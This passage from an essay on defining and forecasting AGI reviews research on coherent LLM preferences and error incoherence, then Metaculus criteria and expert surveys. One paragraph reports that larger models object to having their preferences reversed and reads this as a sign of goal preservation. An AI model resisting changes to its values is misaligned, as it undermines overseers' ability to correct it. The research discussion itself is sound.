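Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

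Because models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the gap between the two means into a probability. The probability is 50% if the means are equal, and it approaches 100% as the mean for $x$ rises further above the other.

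The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models also had fewer cycles. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle like the art-buying agent's in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%.

Consistent answers can exist without any goal, however. A model that ranked 500 cities by population would produce very few cycles too, and nobody would conclude that it wanted cities to grow. Three further tests by Mazeika and colleagues are more relevant to goals:

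- **Gambles:** they compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models.
- **Means to an end:** they wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting points could each lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 7, and one with a 20% chance should be worth 2. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and it disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.
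- **Free answers:** they asked open questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The last result is the most interesting because it connects preferences in one format with choices in another. But the models only gave free-form answers, and no real painting was at stake. In up to 40% of cases, they also named something other than their supposed favourite.

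Some other results suggest that the preferences depend on how people ask. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet it may deny favouring either country when asked directly. Critics also noticed that the order of the options sometimes affects a model's answer more than their content does. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but a preference weaker than the effect of order may be a poor guide to what the model would do.

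Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resembled one another more closely, even across different families of models, and suspect that similar training data is the reason. Human values also come from outside, so the source of these preferences doesn't settle whether the models have values or have only learned which answers their training data favours. That depends on whether the preferences guide action, and the experiment didn't let the models act.

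Mazeika and colleagues tested for something closer to a lasting goal by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models objected more to reversals of strong preferences. We would expect this from a system that tends to preserve its goals, but they say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

### Do errors become less systematic on longer tasks?

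If capable systems pursue goals of their own, their mistakes should have a pattern, because they would keep missing in the direction of what they want. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always says 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A system that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

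Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family several kinds of task, including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had almost the same accuracy as the shorter half, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

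*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that comparison. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the available answers, while a long chain can justify almost any of them. The pattern would then be a property of the questions and little evidence about the models. This seems possible for multiple-choice questions but is less obviously true of software repairs, where longer sequences of actions also had less consistent results.

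The findings about size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

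Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that their measure of incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias, has little to do with the ordinary sense of the word. A rock is perfectly coherent by this standard because it always does the same thing. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones. A reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure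 modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The measure also covers only errors, while the best evidence that a system is goal-directed comes from its successes. Agents that finish a week's worth of software work have to keep adjusting their actions to an assigned aim, whatever pattern their failures follow. A system with its own goal might also do every task correctly for as long as doing so served that goal, leaving no errors to analyse.

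Developers can also reduce variance by averaging the answers from several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues did this, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. If bias contributes 1 to the error and variance contributes 9, averaging nine attempts cuts variance to 1, and its share of the error falls from 90% to 50%. The curator can ask the answerer the same question nine times, but can't send a lender nine letters and average the results. The warning about accidents is therefore well founded for actions that nobody can undo. Hägele and colleagues also worry that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, bias will dominate as the system improves.

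*Utility Engineering* measured how consistently models rank outcomes, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how erratically they carry out tasks. The two papers seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent, but a model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still carry out long tasks erratically. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so they are a weak guide to how reliably a system like Astra pursues an aim.

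### Whether the planning clause is redundant

Intelligence can be defined to include agency, as Legg and Hutter did, but without that definition, broad ability doesn't logically require planning and acting. The answerer could rank all 500 outcomes without cycles, know more than any expert, and still do nothing until the curator typed a question.

Most systems with that much ability will probably become agents, because somebody will put them in a harness that lets them act, and a harness costs far less to build than the model itself. The model needs no inner drive for this to happen, as long as a customer wants it to carry out tasks. Most broadly capable AI products are therefore likely to meet the planning clause, but the clause still excludes a model that people use only for advice.

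This makes the clause an odd way to classify models, because the same weights could fail it and then meet it once an engineer connected them to an email account. That is a drawback if the definition is meant to measure intelligence, but useful if it is meant to warn people about what a machine might do.

Requiring lasting goals would make a definition of AGI much more demanding, and the case that capability brings such goals is weaker. Commercial pressure favours systems that pursue a customer's aims and drop them on request. Training could still produce lasting goals by accident, and one reason to look for them is that larger models disfavour having their preferences reversed. A direct test would be to give a system a long task, cancel it halfway, and see whether the system stops working on it.

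## How the definition changes the forecast

Adding a requirement to a definition of AGI can delay the date when a machine first meets it, but can't bring that date forward. If two people agree about how the technology will develop, but only one thinks AGI must have lasting goals, that person can't consistently expect AGI earlier than the other. Published forecasts are harder to compare because they differ in several requirements at once, and some don't state any.

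*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares three forecasts from 2026. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts an "automated coder" that could replace the human programmers at an AI company, and its member Daniel Kokotajlo expected one in 2028. A panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for a demanding kind of AGI. The three dates span 23 years but are for different things. Benaich grades the report's predictions every year and sensibly requires a prediction with several conditions to be graded on all of them, but this rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check.

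### The two Metaculus questions

The best-known forecasts with exact conditions come from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. It has two questions about AGI, each with four tests. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, from a user called Anthony (2020), and the harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

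| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Understanding | Work out what pronouns refer to in sentences that require common sense | Answer questions well in many academic fields |
| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the exam | Solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
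| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

For example, in "the painting didn't fit in the van because it was too small", a system has to realise that "it" is the van. The human standards differ too. A typical college-educated person should find all the weak tests easy, while only some people need to be able to pass the general tests.

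Both versions also require "a single unified software system". The system must be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while playing the game or building the car. According to notes by the software researcher Andy Matuschak, both versions rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

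In October 2025 the median forecast was 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed medians of 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, and by late in the year the general median had moved to 15 April 2030. Neither question had resolved. The weak median moved only six weeks earlier in a year of very rapid progress, and had slipped to June 2028 in between. A likely reason is that forecasters no longer doubt that AI has most of the abilities the weak question covers, and are mainly guessing when somebody will run the remaining tests and accept the results.

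The names of the questions are a poor guide to how difficult their milestones are. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 median for general AI. That order is strange if you assume general AI has to come first, although medians don't strictly add up like this and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question.

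The forecast also depends on which statistic is reported. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question, has shown an expected date of 2036. An expected date is an average, so a modest chance of a very late arrival can make it much later than the median.

### What would count as passing

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that three of the four weak tests had been met by February 2026. According to Mollick, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the mathematics exam, leaving only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. Newer models can probably pass those three, so this flaw in the argument is little reason to think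 the tests are still far from being met.

The Turing test is the most disputed of the four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. GPT-4.5 succeeded in five-minute conversations, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is equivalent to winning the silver medal. The Loebner Prize can't settle the matter because nobody runs it any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which was about the medal itself, resolved as "Ambiguous".

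Forecasters should give an earlier date for the Atari test if they expect the judges to follow its purpose rather than its wording. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes experiments with Operator, an OpenAI system that controls a web browser. It concludes that Operator satisfied the purpose of the Montezuma's Revenge test, although it struggled with the exact challenge because of its poor vision. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 makes it plausible that a current model has the required ability, but forecasters still need evidence from Montezuma's Revenge itself.

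Judges have some discretion. The general question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote by a small committee. A forecast therefore also depends on whether a developer chooses to make such a statement.

### How joint conditions delay a date

Suppose that each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2028. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed is

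$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

If the tests are perfectly correlated, so that AI passes all of them or none, the chance that it passes them all is 80%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of passing each test and still disagree about whether AGI is more likely than not by 2028.

The effect on dates can be large. Suppose the chance of passing each test within $t$ years is $1 - 2^{-t/3}$, which gives a median of three years. For four independent tests, the joint median is the solution of

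$$\left(1 - 2^{-t/3}\right)^4 = 0.5,$$

which is about eight years. With perfect correlation it is still three.

The unity clause adds another condition, because four separate systems could pass the four tests. The chance that the question resolves is

$$P(\text{all four passed}) \times P(\text{one unified system passes them} \mid \text{all four passed}).$$

The two factors are related. Someone who expects a single broad model to pass everything will think the tests are highly correlated and unity is very likely, say 95%, which makes the total $0.8 \times 0.95 = 76\%$. Someone who expects separate specialists may treat the tests as independent and give unity a 50% chance, which makes the total $0.41 \times 0.5 \approx 20\%$. The unity clause widens the gap between their forecasts from 39 points to 56, even though they still agree about each test.

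Someone who expects a patchwork AGI should therefore be careful with the Metaculus dates. The museum's switchboard clearly fails the clause, and a team of specialists might fail it even if they shared information well enough to count as one agent by other criteria. A robot is harder to classify if it uses a language model to read the model car's instructions and a separately trained program to move its arms. It could describe its progress, so it would meet the behavioural part of the clause, but a strict judge could still say it was cobbled together.

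*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests that forecasting sites tend to give earlier dates than surveys because checkable criteria are narrower and so easier to meet. This explanation makes sense for the weak question. The general question is narrow in some ways, but it also requires a robot, which most recent definitions of AGI don't. An AI could do all the world's office work and still fail to meet its criteria because it couldn't build the car.

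### Every task or every occupation

Surveys show that researchers can give very different forecasts for two definitions that seem nearly equivalent. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and it published the results in January 2024. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. It also asked when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, which it called full automation of labour. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

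An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" makes people imagine a whole nurse or judge, while "task" makes them think of something smaller. A coherent view of the technology and a literal reading of both questions could not produce this gap.

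Sarma and colleagues give an explanation that doesn't fit the survey. They say full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but researchers were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. In one place they also describe high-level machine intelligence as doing most professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey and is a much lower standard than beating people at every task. A reader who relied on it would underestimate how capable a machine researchers expected in 2047.

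The 2022 survey had given medians of 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, so in a single year the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues say that asking about the same definition in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. A 13-year shift between surveys is therefore informative only if the questions stay the same.

In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the latest large one, although researchers had answered it before reasoning models appeared. A more recent source is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the eighth round of a separate, regularly repeated survey. In April and May 2026 it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term predictions, about AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available system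 that:

- outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Lee gives the 2050 figure without the condition, which makes the experts sound more confident than they were. The overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%. It would reach 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, though medians from a panel don't combine exactly.

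The same experts expected AI to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success by 2030, two decades before their 2050 date for AGI. They also expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If Astra's 80% horizon is about seven hours, as its results on week-long tasks suggest, the eight-hour milestone is close. The experts were too cautious about software, which gives some reason to suspect that their AGI date is too late, but reliable software work is a small part of what their definition of AGI requires.

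### Forecasts without the word AGI

Forecasters can avoid these problems by predicting something more specific. Sarma and colleagues list eight targets that forecasters use, including automated AI research, AI that could do almost all remote work, and "transformative" AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The table compares these three with the clauses of the composite definition.

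| Target | Level | Breadth | Integration | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Able to replace nearly all the researchers | One field | Not required | Useful for the work, but not required |
| Almost all remote work | Matches or beats the best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not required | Needed for long projects |
| Transformative economic growth | None stated | None stated | Not required | Not required |

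Automating AI research requires much less breadth than AGI does, so it could happen much earlier, and it could bring AGI forward by speeding up the research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but not on what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is narrower still, since it only has to write the code. By November the project had published an update whose title included the claim that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

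Forecasts about remote work still require breadth, so their dates depend heavily on the level of performance they require. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will do most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AI that beats the 90th percentile of professionals. The two forecasts are compatible because the first requires only work that an employer would barely accept, while the second requires work better than nearly every professional's. Mertens and colleagues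 also chose tasks that language models could plausibly attempt, whereas the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation.

A definition based on economic growth drops all four clauses and adds a requirement that people use the technology. Forecasters often define transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration in growth, which would mean about 30% a year for the world economy. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world growth five years *after* AGI is 7.4%, though only 35 people have answered. By that estimate, AGI could arrive years before it became transformative, if it ever did. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues avoided the issue in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by asking economists, AI company employees and three other groups about AI's effect on the US economy.

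Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories adopted it. AI could spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

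Fixing the definition doesn't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are a handful of famous mathematical problems, so the disagreement could hardly have been about definitions. OpenAI's models have since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.
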